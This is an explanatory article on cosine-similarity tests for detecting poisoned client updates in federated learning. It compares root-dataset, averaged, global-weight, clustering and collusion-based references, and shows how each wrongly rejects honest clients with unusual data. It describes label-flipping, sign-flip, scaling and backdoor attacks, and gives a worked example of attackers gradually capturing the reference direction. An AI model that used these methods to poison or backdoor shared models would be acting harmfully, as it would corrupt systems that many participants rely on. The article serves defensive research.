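# Cosine-Similarity Tests for Poisoned Updates in Federated Learning, and Why They Reject Honest Clients with Unusual Data

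## Federated learning, poisoned updates and the angle between two updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations that hold it. A central server coordinates the training among participants, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Their examples were the photos and typed text on people's phones, which are good training material but too private to collect in one place. Google has since used federated learning for next-word prediction on its Android keyboard, and more than ten pharmaceutical companies have used it for drug discovery.

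The server never receives the training data, so it cannot check what a client trained on. It receives only an update, a long list of numbers that a malicious client can choose freely. Many defences therefore examine only these updates. A common one measures the angle between a client's update and the server's reference direction, and discards or down-weights the update if the angle is too large. An honest client with unusual data can also send an update that fails this test.

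### One training round

For present purposes a neural network is a vector *w* of parameters. One of the digit-recognition networks that McMahan and colleagues trained has 1,663,370 of them. Training proceeds in rounds of three steps:

1. The server sends the current global model *w* to all clients, or to a random selection of them.
2. Each client *i* starts from *w* and trains on its own data, usually by stochastic gradient descent: it takes a small batch of examples, computes the direction in which the model's error on them falls fastest, and moves the parameters a little that way. After one or more such steps it has a local model *wᵢ*, and it sends the server the difference, *gᵢ* = *wᵢ* − *w*. This difference is the client update.
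3. The server combines the client updates into a single change and applies it to the global model.

The procedure for combining updates in the third step is the aggregation rule. The standard one is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, which weights each client by the size of its dataset. If client *i* holds *nᵢ* of the *N* training examples, the change to the global model is

*g* = Σ (*nᵢ* / *N*) *gᵢ*.

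A client with 300 of 1,000 examples thus contributes three tenths of the change.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single malicious client can make any fixed weighted sum of updates, including an average, equal any vector it chooses. Suppose ten clients have equal weight and the attacker wants the average to equal some vector *U*. It sends 10*U* minus the sum of the other nine updates, so those nine cancel and the average is *U*. Hitting *U* exactly requires knowing the other updates, and Blanchard and colleagues assume the attacker has that knowledge. Without it, an attacker can still come close by sending a vector so long that the other updates have little effect on the average.

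### What a malicious client can send

A client can poison its data and then train as the protocol prescribes, which is called data poisoning, or it can tamper with the update directly, which is called model poisoning. Four attacks recur in the literature.

In label flipping, the simplest form of data poisoning, the client keeps its images but changes their labels. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) tested a version that changes label *l* out of *M* classes to *M* − 1 − *l*. With the ten digits, every 0 becomes a 9 and every 3 becomes a 6.

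In a sign-flip attack, the client trains honestly and then reverses its update. *SecureAFL* (2026) defines the attack as inverting the sign of every element of the update. In *CoSIFL* (2025), the client multiplies an honest gradient by a negative constant, which can change the gradient's length as well as its direction.

Scaling multiplies the malicious update by a large positive factor. Cao and colleagues set the factor equal to the number of clients. With a hundred clients of equal weight, averaging divides each update by a hundred, and the factor restores the malicious update to its original size.

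A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only on inputs carrying a chosen trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels. To create one, a malicious client copies some of its training images, adds the trigger to the copies, gives them the label the attacker wants, and trains on the enlarged dataset. Attackers often combine this with scaling, and Cao and colleagues call the combination a "scaling attack".

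Some of these attacks are untargeted, meaning they are meant to ruin the model, and experimenters measure their success by the error rate on ordinary test data. A targeted attack is meant to change the model's answers only on inputs the attacker chooses, so experimenters also report an attack success rate, the share of those inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer. Ordinary accuracy may not reveal a targeted attack. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, 20 of 100 clients ran the scaling attack against FedAvg on handwritten digits. The model misclassified only 2% of clean test images but gave the attacker's label to every image with the trigger.

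The attacks in *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) were milder and had less effect. Ten clients fine-tuned the last layer of an image model that already recognised sketches well, and the malicious ones poisoned their data but did not enlarge their updates. The backdoor succeeded on 21.9% of triggered images when three clients were malicious, 31.3% when five were, and only 54.7% even when all ten were. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.8 percentage points. Label flipping had little effect unless the attacker relabelled most of the examples in the targeted class.

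### Krum and trimmed mean

Some defences compare the updates with one another and need no trusted reference. Two of these are common baselines in poisoning research.

Blanchard and colleagues' Krum rule assumes that at most *f* of *n* clients are malicious. For each update, the server sums the squared distances to the *n* − *f* − 2 nearest other updates. It then applies only the update with the smallest sum.

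Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed trimmed mean in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. This method treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the values that the clients sent for a parameter, removes a fixed fraction from the top and from the bottom, and changes the parameter by the average of the rest.

The mathematical guarantees for both rules assume that honest clients are statistically alike. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, while Yin and colleagues assume that every machine's training data come from one distribution. Under these assumptions, honest updates cluster, and distance from the cluster is a reasonable sign of a bad update. When clients' data differ, an honest client's update may lie outside the cluster simply because of that difference.

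### Cosine similarity

Distance mixes two properties of an update, its direction and its length. Cosine similarity isolates the direction. For two vectors *a* and *b* it is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖).

The result runs from 1, for vectors that point the same way, through 0, for vectors at right angles, to −1, for opposite ones.

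In a model with two parameters, the reference direction might be *r* = (4, 3), which has length 5. If a client sends (3, 4), also of length 5, the inner product is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. If the client flips the sign and sends (−3, −4), the cosine becomes −0.96. If another client sends (0, −5), the inner product is −15 and the cosine is −0.6, an angle of about 127 degrees, so on balance this update undoes part of what the reference would do. The same formula applies to a model with a million parameters.

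Suppose the first client multiplies its update by 100 and sends (300, 400). The inner product and the length in the denominator both grow by a factor of 100, so the cosine is still 0.96. A test that checks only the angle would therefore treat this update the same as the original. But if nine other clients send exactly (4, 3), the mean of all ten updates is (33.6, 42.7). This mean is about eleven times as long as an honest update and points almost exactly in the attacker's direction, with a cosine above 0.999.

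A cosine test therefore needs a separate limit on the length of updates. FLTrust, a defence by Cao and colleagues, weights each client update by its cosine with an update that the server computes from its own small clean dataset, and rescales every client update to the length of the server's. When they tested it against the scaling attack on handwritten digits, the full defence had a test error of 5%. Without the rescaling, the error was 94%, although the enlarged updates did not plant a working backdoor.

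Cosine tests are still used, partly because they are simple. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, wanted a server that could prove to outsiders that it had filtered and averaged correctly, without revealing any client's update. They chose a cosine threshold because inner products and comparisons take little computation to prove cryptographically, whereas the sorting in a median and the data-dependent selection in Krum take much more.

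### Clients with different data

Data are independent and identically distributed, or IID, when every example is drawn separately from the same source. If the server could shuffle one dataset and divide it among the clients, each client's share would be IID and would resemble the whole. Client data in federated learning are rarely IID. A phone, for example, holds its owner's photos and messages, and McMahan and colleagues treated such unrepresentative datasets as a defining feature of the problem. When client datasets come from different distributions, the data are called non-IID, or heterogeneous.

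The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes several ways clients' datasets can differ. Experiments most often use label skew, where clients hold the classes in different proportions but examples of any one class look alike across clients. For example, kangaroos appear mostly in photos from Australia and from zoos. The inputs themselves can also differ, as handwriting does between writers, and clients can label the same input differently, as people do when they judge the tone of a sentence. The amount of data per client can vary widely too. Real federated datasets probably mix all of these differences.

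Most experiments split a public dataset artificially among the clients. Cao and colleagues randomly divide the clients into *M* groups, one per class. A training example goes to the group for its own class with probability *q*, and to each other group with probability (1 − *q*)/(*M* − 1). Each client within a group is equally likely to receive it. MNIST, for example, has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits in ten classes. With a hundred clients and *q* = 0.5, a typical client gets about 300 images of one digit and 33 of each other digit. At *q* = 0.1 the split is IID, and higher values make it more skewed.

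The other common method draws each client's class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of shares that add up to one. Its concentration parameter, α, controls how even the shares tend to be. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, drew class shares for each of a hundred clients and gave every client 500 images in those proportions. All clients approach the same mix as α grows without limit, and each holds a single class as α falls towards zero. This kind of skew lowers accuracy even without an attacker. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, FedAvg reached only 30.1% accuracy in the most skewed settings, against 86.0% for centralised training.

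Even a moderate value of α gives clients lopsided data. Perifanis and Pavlidis used α = 0.35 to divide ten classes of sketches among ten clients. Smiley faces made up 39% of one client's drawings and suns 35% of another's, while several clients had only the guaranteed minimum of 20 drawings in some classes.

Values of α from different papers should be compared with care, because papers differ in how they describe these values and how they define α. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed the practice in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* and class values from about 0.3 to 1 as medium, while *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) calls 0.5 severe. *Rethinking LoRA* assigns α to every class, whereas Hsu and colleagues divide a total of α among all classes, so that each of ten classes receives a tenth of it. Different settings can be compared by the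 chance that two random examples from one client belong to the same class. With ten balanced classes, this chance is 0.10 for IID data and about 0.28 for *q* = 0.5. For α = 0.5, it is 0.25 under the *Rethinking LoRA* formula and 0.70 under that of Hsu and colleagues.

Nguyen and colleagues describe another variant that draws the shares class by class. One draw for five clients might send 15% of a class to the first client, 52% to the second, and 10%, 20% and 3% to the others. The clients also end up with datasets of different sizes. Nguyen and colleagues warn that splits with a fixed α mostly change the label proportions and leave out other features of real deployments, such as a long tail of very small clients and devices that drop in and out. Results on such splits can therefore look better than they would in practice. They recommend keeping real client boundaries wherever a dataset has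 them, such as by treating each writer in a handwriting collection as a client.

### Two ways for a test to be wrong

A test that filters updates can mistakenly reject an honest update or accept a malicious one. Its honest rejection rate is the share of honest updates it rejects.

Suppose the server rejects every update with a negative cosine. In the two-parameter example, it rejects (0, −5) even if an honest client's data produced it, and accepts (3, 4) even if an attacker designed it. A stricter threshold catches more attackers but also rejects more honest clients. Differences between client datasets spread out the cosines of honest updates, and once these overlap with the cosines of malicious updates, no threshold can avoid both errors.

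Accepting a malicious update can ruin the whole model. When Cao and colleagues ran an attack designed against Krum, with 20% of clients malicious and digits split with *q* = 0.5, Krum's test error rose from 10% to 91%.

Discarding honest updates reduces accuracy even when nobody attacks. On CIFAR-10 with no malicious clients, Cao and colleagues measured a test error of 16% for FedAvg, 24% for trimmed mean and 54% for Krum, and they attribute such gaps to the updates that the robust rules leave out. On handwritten digits without an attack, Krum's error was 10%, against 4% for FedAvg, whether the data were IID or split with *q* = 0.5, so label skew is not the only cause. Krum applies one update in a hundred, so it discards most of the honest updates in every round, however similar the clients are.

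## Where the reference direction comes from

The ideal reference direction would be the average of the honest clients' updates. The server cannot compute this average without knowing which clients are honest, so it uses a substitute. It may train an update on its own data, average all the clients' updates, use the global model's weights, or take the direction from the largest group of similar clients. Each substitute depends on an assumption about the clients or their data, and the test becomes unreliable when that assumption is false.

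### An update trained on a root dataset

FLTrust takes its reference from the server's own small dataset, called the root dataset. In every round the server trains the current global model on it, just as a client would. Clients can influence this reference only through the global model the server starts from.

The organisation that runs the server has to collect and label the root dataset. Cao and colleagues point to Google, whose employees typed on its phone keyboard to create one for next-word prediction. For digit recognition, they suggest hiring people to label some digits. This work is affordable only if the dataset is small, and their default was 100 examples. They tested root datasets of 50 to 500 handwritten digits with *q* = 0.5. With 100 examples, the model under attack was about as accurate as one trained by FedAvg without an attack, and larger root datasets helped only slightly.

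A hundred examples are too few to train a good model. When the server trained on the root dataset alone, its model misclassified 21% of test digits, against 5% for FLTrust. The dataset can still supply a reference direction, which only needs to be roughly right. When Cao and colleagues also included the server's update in the average with the clients' updates, test error rose from 5% to 7% without an attack, and from 6% to 94% under an attack designed against FLTrust.

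These experiments support using 100 examples more strongly than the theory does. Cao and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the learned model can be from the best possible one, but part of that limit grows with the square root of *d*/*n*₀, where *d* is the number of parameters and *n*₀ the number of root examples. For a million parameters and 100 examples this factor is 100, so the guarantee is loose. The proof also assumes that the error function has only one minimum, which is not true of neural networks.

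The root dataset must not be poisoned. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if the data come from the internet or if an insider tampers with them. Staff can at least check each example by hand, since there are only 100.

The root dataset must also be representative, with roughly the same mix of examples as all the clients' data combined, which is harder to ensure when the server cannot see that data. In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues drew the root examples at random from the same pool as the clients' data, which a real server could not do. Their proof also assumes that the root dataset and every client's dataset come from one distribution, so it does not cover non-IID clients.

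Even a random sample can miss rare classes. If a class makes up 1% of all data, 100 random examples will contain none of it about 37% of the time. The reference direction then reflects nothing the model could learn about that class from a client that specialises in it. The datasets in the FLTrust experiments had only six to ten classes, so this problem would rarely have arisen. Cao and colleagues did test root datasets that contained too much of one class, and FLTrust tolerated a moderate imbalance but not a severe one.

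### The average of what the clients send

A server with no data of its own can use the clients' average as the reference. Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu (2019), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging*, proposed a rule of this kind. Their server compares the current round's average with each client's whole local model *wᵢ*, not with its update *gᵢ*:

1. The server averages the local models, giving more weight to clients with larger datasets and better records in earlier rounds.
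2. It computes the cosine between each local model and this average.
3. It compares the mean of these scores with their median. If the mean is lower, it removes clients that score more than *ξ* standard deviations below the median. Otherwise, it removes clients that score more than *ξ* standard deviations above the median.
4. It averages the remaining models, raises *ξ*, and repeats the test until it removes nobody. In the experiments *ξ* started at 2 and rose by 0.5 each time.

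High scores can be suspicious here because the average includes the attackers' models. If a few attackers send enormous values, the average points in almost the same direction as their models, so their cosines are close to 1 and honest clients' cosines are lower. The rule assumes that more than half of the clients are honest, so that the median score belongs to an honest client.

When the cosine compares whole models instead of updates, it can be close to 1 even if the updates point in opposite directions, because all local models start from the same global model. Suppose the global model is (30, −40) and two clients send the updates (4, 3) and (−4, −3), whose cosine is −1. Their local models are (34, −37) and (26, −43), whose cosine is 0.98. A threshold of zero would not separate such scores, but a cut-off in standard deviations adapts to their narrow range.

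The drawback is that the server can reject clients over very small differences. If seven clients score 0.990 and three score 0.980, the standard deviation is about 0.005 and the cut-off about 0.981, so the server removes the three. It would also remove them if the gap were a hundred times smaller. The three could be attackers or honest clients who share an unusual kind of data.

Muñoz-González and colleagues tested the rule with 30% bad clients. With ten clients and a label-flipping attack on handwritten digits, its test error was 3.0%, compared with 8.5% for FedAvg. However, they divided the training data equally and at random, so almost no honest clients had unusual data. The nearest equivalent was a set of clients with random noise added to their images. These clients followed the protocol, but the researchers counted them as bad, and on handwritten digits the server permanently blocked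 all of them.

### How attackers capture the reference

When the reference depends on earlier updates, attackers can move it gradually. This feedback loop is reference capture:

1. The attackers send updates that lean towards their goal but stay close enough to the reference to pass.
2. The server accepts these updates, so the average leans the same way.
3. The server uses that average as its next reference. The attackers' direction now scores higher, and honest clients on the other side score lower.
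4. The attackers lean further. Some honest clients start to fail the test, which leaves fewer updates to pull the average back.

Attackers can follow the reference without inside information. Clients receive the new global model each round, and subtracting the previous model from it gives the direction of the last average.

A small example shows how a minority of attackers can take control of the reference direction. Suppose ten clients, four of them attackers, send updates of equal length for a model with two parameters. The server rejects any update more than 60° from the previous average, which starts at 0°. The six honest updates always point at −40°, −20°, 0°, 0°, 20° and 40°, and the attackers always send updates 59° anticlockwise from the previous average.

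In the first round every client passes, and the average moves to 25°. The honest client at −40° is now 65° away and fails in the second round. The average then moves to 42°, and the client at −20° fails in the third. By the seventh round the reference is at 145° and all six honest clients fail. The honest clients whose data puts their updates furthest from the attackers' fail first. In real training, honest updates would change direction as the model got worse and would pull against the attackers' updates, so the attackers could take longer to capture the reference or could move it only part of the way.

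Keeping a record of each client's past verdicts can strengthen the loop. In the rule of Muñoz-González and colleagues, a client with *g* good verdicts and *b* bad ones has a reliability weight of (3 + *g*)/(6 + *g* + *b*). After five rounds, a client that always passed has a weight of 8/11, and one that always failed has 3/11. The rule eventually blocks a client permanently if it keeps failing. If attackers have already shifted the reference direction, the records raise their weights and lower those of the honest clients that the test rejects.

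A server can slow capture of the reference direction by averaging updates over many rounds. In *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Spatial-temporal Analysis of Local Model Updates* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021), the server keeps a running average *v* of past updates. Each round, it combines the client updates into one vector Δ, replaces *v* with *βv* + (1 − *β*)Δ, and computes the cosine between Δ and the new *v*. If the cosine is zero or negative, the server discards the whole round. Otherwise, it moves the model along *v*, taking a smaller step when the cosine is small. This protects against a sudden attack in which most of the clients in one round are malicious, but it assumes that training keeps moving in broadly the same direction and that the earlier rounds were mostly honest.

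The server updates the running average before testing the round, so even a discarded round changes the average. If *β* = 0.9 and attackers control the combined update and reverse it in every round, the server discards the first six rounds, but each one shrinks *v*. In the seventh round *v* reverses, and the server accepts the attack. Few attackers could control seven rounds in a row, but updating *v* only after a round passed the test would remove this weakness.

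### The weights of the global model

The server can also use the global model's weights as the reference vector. *Secure Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering* (Yaldiz, Zhang and Avestimehr, 2023) does this in a defence called CosDefense. Unusually, CosDefense treats an update as suspicious when its cosine similarity with the reference is high.

CosDefense uses only the last layer of the network, which turns internal features into a score for each class. To see which layer best reflected a client's data, Yaldiz and colleagues trained ten separate models on differently skewed sets of handwritten digits. The last layer differed most between models.

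They treat high cosines as suspicious because they expect honest updates to align less and less with the existing weights as training converges. They expect attackers who want to stop the model from improving to send updates that stay aligned with those weights. This makes some geometric sense, because an update parallel to the last layer's weights scales all the class scores up or down together and so normally leaves the model's answers unchanged.

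Yaldiz and colleagues checked this with an attack in which 30% of the clients are malicious and try to give the combined update a negative inner product with the true one. When the attack began in round 200, the average cosine with the weights rose sharply. After 1,000 rounds, CosDefense reached 83% accuracy on handwritten digits and 52% on CIFAR-10. Krum and an undefended server were at about 10% on both, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. This was the only attack they tested, and CosDefense would not catch an attack whose updates do not align with the weights.

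Honest updates can align with the weights too. Many training programs use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and so adds a component to the update that points opposite to the weights. CosDefense takes the absolute value of the cosine, so this component can make an honest update look suspicious.

CosDefense rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and rejects every client whose score is above the mean. Unless all the scores are equal, at least one is above the mean, so the server rejects at least one client in every round, even when all the clients are honest. If the scores are spread evenly around the mean, it rejects about half the clients.

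*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (Palit, 2025) treats a high cosine with the global model as a good sign because it suggests agreement with the consensus. But Palit's formulas treat each submission as a full local model, whereas CosDefense uses the update. If the global model is (30, −40) and the update is (4, 3), the update has a cosine of 0 with the global model, while the resulting local model has a cosine of 0.995 with it. Palit's score therefore mostly rewards small changes.

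Palit combines cosine similarity with the length of the client's update and the update's effect on accuracy, measured on the server's own validation data. In a test on CIFAR-10, the system scored 0.53 at ranking malicious clients as more suspicious than honest ones, where guessing would score 0.5.

### The largest group of clients

The server can also compare the updates in pairs, group similar ones, and trust the largest group instead of averaging all the updates. Li and colleagues do this before applying their running average, splitting the clients into two clusters by cosine similarity. If every pair of updates from different clusters has a similarity below a set threshold, they reject the smaller cluster. Otherwise, they keep all the clients.

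*GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) adds a learning phase, which assumes that there are no attackers in the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds. During this phase, the server compares the last-layer gradients of all clients in pairs, divides the clients into two clusters and keeps the larger, denser one. It records the mean and standard deviation of the cosines in that cluster. In later rounds, it rejects any client whose similarity score is too many standard deviations above or below the mean, so a client can be rejected for being too similar as well as too different.

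GShield needs clean early rounds instead of a root dataset. Sameera and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by keeping the attackers out until the learning phase had ended. After that, GShield performed well against label flipping. In one test on network traffic data, 25% of clients were malicious and the learning phase lasted five rounds. The final model recognised 77% of the examples in the class that the attackers had relabelled, compared with less than 1% with Krum, trimmed mean and two other defences.

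The learning phase can also create a bias against honest clients with unusual data. The clustering method always produces two clusters, even when every client is honest. Clients in the smaller cluster contribute nothing to the profile of normal behaviour, so their updates may continue to look abnormal for the rest of training.

Trusting the largest group also requires an honest majority in each round, which is a stronger condition than an honest majority overall. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random each round, malicious clients will be the majority in about 39 of every 1,000 rounds.

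### Similarity as a sign of collusion

Some defences use the same pairwise cosines in the opposite way and suspect clients that resemble one another too closely. They are meant to stop an attacker who joins under multiple false identities, called sybils. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) showed that a few sybils can be enough. They gave each of ten honest clients images of a single digit, then added sybils whose images of 1 were labelled 7. One sybil made the model classify 36% of 1s as 7s, and two raised this to 96%. Only one honest client held any 1s, so two sybils outnumbered it.

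The FoolsGold defence lowers a client's weight when its updates closely resemble another client's. In the full design, the server adds up each client's updates over all rounds, so that random variation between batches tends to cancel out, and compares each pair of totals. A client's initial weight is 1 minus its highest cosine with another client, so two sybils with a cosine of 0.95 each start with a weight of 0.05.

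An honest client may slightly resemble the sybils by chance. If its cosine with each sybil is 0.2, a correction that Fung and colleagues call pardoning multiplies this by 0.2/0.95, which reduces it to about 0.04 and gives the client a weight of 0.96. Further rescaling raises the honest client's weight to 1 and lowers the sybils' weights to 0.

FoolsGold does not require most clients to be honest. It prevented the attack even when 990 sybils joined ten honest clients. It was weakest against a single attacker, because there was no second attacker with similar updates. In one single-attacker test, on network intrusion data, it penalised an honest client for supposedly colluding with the attacker.

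Fung and colleagues state that the method relies on honest clients having sufficiently different data. Two honest clients whose updates had a cosine similarity of 0.95 would lose their influence, as sybils do. Fung and colleagues varied the overlap between clients' data from none to complete, and the attack success rate stayed below 1%. Even with IID data, honest clients trained on different random batches, which kept their updates from being too similar. However, the attack success rate does not measure how much weight honest clients lost.

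*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to fine-tuning large language models. Clients train a small set of added parameters, about 17 million for a model with 6.7 billion. The server links two clients if the cosine between their updates exceeds 0.8. It then describes each client by its position in the network, including its number of links and its average closeness to the others. Finally, the server looks for a cluster of clients with similar positions that contains more than half of all clients, and ignores the clients outside it.

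FedGraph therefore treats similar updates as suspicious but also relies on the majority being honest. Chen and colleagues give two examples, each with six honest clients and four attackers who are all linked to one another. In one example, the honest clients have no links, which matches the idea that attackers agree more than honest clients do. In the other, all six honest clients are linked to one another, forming a larger group than the attackers. FedGraph can handle both cases because the six honest clients occupy similar positions each time. If three of them had links and three had none, the honest clients would not form a majority with similar positions.

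With the default threshold of 0.8, FedGraph caught 95.5% of malicious updates on average and rejected 2.3% of honest ones. At 0.70 it caught 85.0% and rejected 8.3%, since a lower threshold links more honest clients together. Detection was best at intermediate levels of difference between clients, averaging 98.3% when the Dirichlet parameter α was 10 or 100, compared with 85.3% at α = 0.1 and 91.8% with IID data. Chen and colleagues created these differences by dividing texts by length, so the results may not apply to clients that differ in topic or language.

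### When each reading is right

Whether similarity is reassuring or suspicious depends on how much honest clients have in common. Suppose each honest update is the sum of a shared part *c* and an individual part *uᵢ* that comes from the client's own data. If the individual parts all have length ‖*u*‖ and are at right angles to *c* and to one another, the cosine between any two honest updates is

‖*c*‖² / (‖*c*‖² + ‖*u*‖²).

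This cosine is 0.8 when the individual part is half as long as the shared part, 0.5 when they are equally long, and 0.2 when the individual part is twice as long. Attackers who pursue the same goal with similar poisoned data may send updates whose cosines with each other are near 1 in all three cases.

Krum and trimmed mean assume that honest clients form a tight group, which is true when the individual parts are small. When those parts are large, the attackers may form the tightest group instead. This happened when Fung and colleagues tested Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several updates, on non-IID data. It removed scattered honest clients and kept the sybils. A collusion test works well when honest clients are this scattered, but becomes less reliable as they grow more alike.

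Some federations fit neither assumption. Two hospitals in the same city may treat almost identical patients, while a third treats only children. A test that uses the majority as its reference could reject the children's hospital, and a test for collusion could penalise the other two for sending similar updates.

| Source of the reference | What the server assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Root dataset (Cao and colleagues) | The data are clean and representative | Poisoned or unbalanced data give a misleading direction |
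| Current average (Muñoz-González and colleagues) | More than half of the clients are honest and score alike | It can remove a small honest group with unusual data |
| Past averages (Li and colleagues) | Earlier rounds were mostly honest and training keeps its direction | Attackers can capture the reference over several rounds |
| Global model's weights (Yaldiz and colleagues) | Only malicious updates align strongly with the weights | It rejects someone in almost every round, and attacks that do not align pass |
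| Largest group (Sameera and colleagues) | The early rounds are clean and honest clients resemble one another | Unusual honest clients fall outside the profile |
| Similarity as collusion (Fung and colleagues) | Honest clients differ more than attackers do | Similar honest clients lose weight, and a lone attacker can pass |
| Similarity network (Chen and colleagues) | An honest majority occupies similar positions in the network | Honest clients with mixed patterns of links may not form a majority group |

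## How a cosine is turned into a decision

The server computes the cosine between each client's update and the reference direction. It then either rejects updates whose cosine falls below a threshold or weights every update by a function of its cosine. Zero is a common cutoff. If the reference is a gradient descent step on a root dataset, a negative cosine means that a small enough step along the client's update would increase the loss on that dataset.

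### What the sign of the cosine means

Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are. Let *L*(*w*) be the loss of the model *w* on the root dataset. Its gradient ∇*L*(*w*) is the vector that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the server takes a single training step on the root dataset with learning rate β, its update is

*g*₀ = −β ∇*L*(*w*).

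Now suppose the server moves the model a small distance along a client's update instead, from *w* to *w* + ε*gᵢ*. To first order, which means ignoring the curvature of the loss, the change in the loss is

*L*(*w* + ε*gᵢ*) − *L*(*w*) ≈ ε ∇*L*(*w*) · *gᵢ* = −(ε/β) *g*₀ · *gᵢ*.

Since ε and β are positive, the loss falls when the inner product *g*₀ · *gᵢ* is positive and rises when it is negative. The cosine has the same sign as the inner product, so a sign test checks whether a small step along the client's update would improve the model on the root dataset.

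An update's effect on the model's performance on the root examples does not show whether the client is malicious. An honest client may hold many examples of a class that the root dataset lacks, and learning that class may make the model slightly worse on the others. An attacker can send an update that improves the model on the root examples and also plants a backdoor.

The approximation can fail when steps are large. Suppose a model has one parameter, *w*, its loss is *w*²/2, and *w* is currently 1. An update of −3 has the right sign, but it moves *w* to −2 and raises the loss from 0.5 to 2. The derivation also assumes the server takes one step. If it takes several, *g*₀ is the sum of steps from different points, and its direction can differ from that of the gradient at *w*.

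In *Zeno++* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019), the server applies each gradient as soon as it arrives, so it cannot compare that gradient with other updates or rely on an honest majority. In a first version, the server measured the loss on its own validation data before and after each proposed step, and subtracted a penalty for the length of the step. Computing the loss for every proposal is slow, so Zeno++ estimates the improvement from the inner product of the proposed gradient and the server's own gradient, which the server can reuse for several proposals.

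### The FLTrust rule

FLTrust uses the same comparison, but turns the cosine into a weight. Each round has six steps:

1. The clients train the current global model on their own data, and the server trains it on the root dataset to obtain the reference *g*₀.
2. The server computes the cosine *cᵢ* between each client update *gᵢ* and *g*₀.
3. It gives each client a trust score *tᵢ*, which equals *cᵢ* if the cosine is positive and 0 otherwise.
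4. It rescales each update to the length of the reference: *ḡᵢ* = (‖*g*₀‖ / ‖*gᵢ*‖) *gᵢ*.
5. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score: *g* = Σ *tᵢ* *ḡᵢ* / Σ *tᵢ*.
6. It changes the global model from *w* to *w* + α*g*, where α is the server's learning rate.

The third step rejects some updates and weights the rest. An update with a cosine of −0.1 has no influence, and one with a cosine of 0.1 has an eighth of the weight of one with a cosine of 0.8. Unlike in FedAvg, the size of a client's dataset does not affect its weight. If no client has a positive cosine, the formula in the fifth step divides by zero, so the server needs a fallback, such as applying its own update.

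Rescaling shortens long updates and lengthens short ones. Cao and colleagues reason that short updates are more likely to come from honest clients, so lengthening them reduces the influence of malicious updates. Because the weights are never negative and add to 1, the combined update cannot be longer than the reference.

### An example with three clients

Suppose the reference is (2, 0), and two honest clients, A and B, and one malicious client send the following updates.

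| Client | Update | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest A | (1.6, 1.2) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (1.6, 1.2) |
| Honest B | (−3, 4) | −0.6 | 0 | (−1.2, 1.6) |
| Malicious | (6, −8) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (1.2, −1.6) |

The server drops B. The other trust scores add up to 1.4, so the combined update changes the first parameter by (0.8 × 1.6 + 0.6 × 1.2)/1.4, which is about 1.43, and the second by (0.8 × 1.2 − 0.6 × 1.6)/1.4, which is 0.

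The rescaled updates of the two honest clients alone would average (0.2, 1.4). Both updates would increase the second parameter, but the attacker's update cancels that increase completely. The reference could not prevent this because its second component is zero, which gives no information about which way that parameter should move. B failed the test because its data led to a decrease in the first parameter, and the attacker passed by agreeing with the reference on that parameter.

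The limit on length helped, because plain averaging of the original updates would have given about (1.53, −0.93), which moves the second parameter in the attacker's direction.

### FLTrust's results in 2021

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets, counting two divisions of the MNIST digits separately. The other four were Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10, CH-MNIST (tissue images from patients with colorectal cancer) and HAR (sensor readings from people's phones). The HAR task was to recognise activities such as walking and sitting, and each of the 30 phone users was a client. Cao and colleagues divided each of the other datasets among 100 clients, except CH-MNIST, which they divided among 40. They used *q* = 0.5 for all of these divisions except one of MNIST, which was IID.

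In the main experiments, 20% of the clients were malicious. The table gives test errors. The "worst attack" is whichever of these four untargeted attacks caused the highest error: label flipping, an attack designed against Krum, one designed against trimmed mean, and an adaptive attack designed against FLTrust.

| Dataset | FedAvg, no attack | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, worst attack | Trimmed mean, worst attack |
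|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | 4% | 4% | 4% | 13% |
| MNIST, *q* = 0.5 | 4% | 5% | 6% | 23% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 11% | 14% | 34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16% | 18% | 20% | 72% |
| HAR | 3% | 4% | 5% | 36% |
| CH-MNIST | 10% | 10% | 13% | 55% |

Under these attacks, FLTrust's error was at most four percentage points higher than FedAvg's error without an attack. With FLTrust, the scaling attack's backdoor worked on at most 3% of triggered inputs. On CIFAR-10 it worked on 2% with FLTrust, 96% with trimmed mean and 100% with FedAvg.

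The experiments suited the method because server and clients each took one training step per round, so each update was a negative gradient multiplied by the learning rate, as in the derivation above. It is also hard to tell from the results how the server treated individual honest clients. With *q* = 0.5 and a hundred clients, about ten clients specialise in each digit and all the others hold some examples of it, so the server could drop several honest clients in a round without much effect on the model's overall error.

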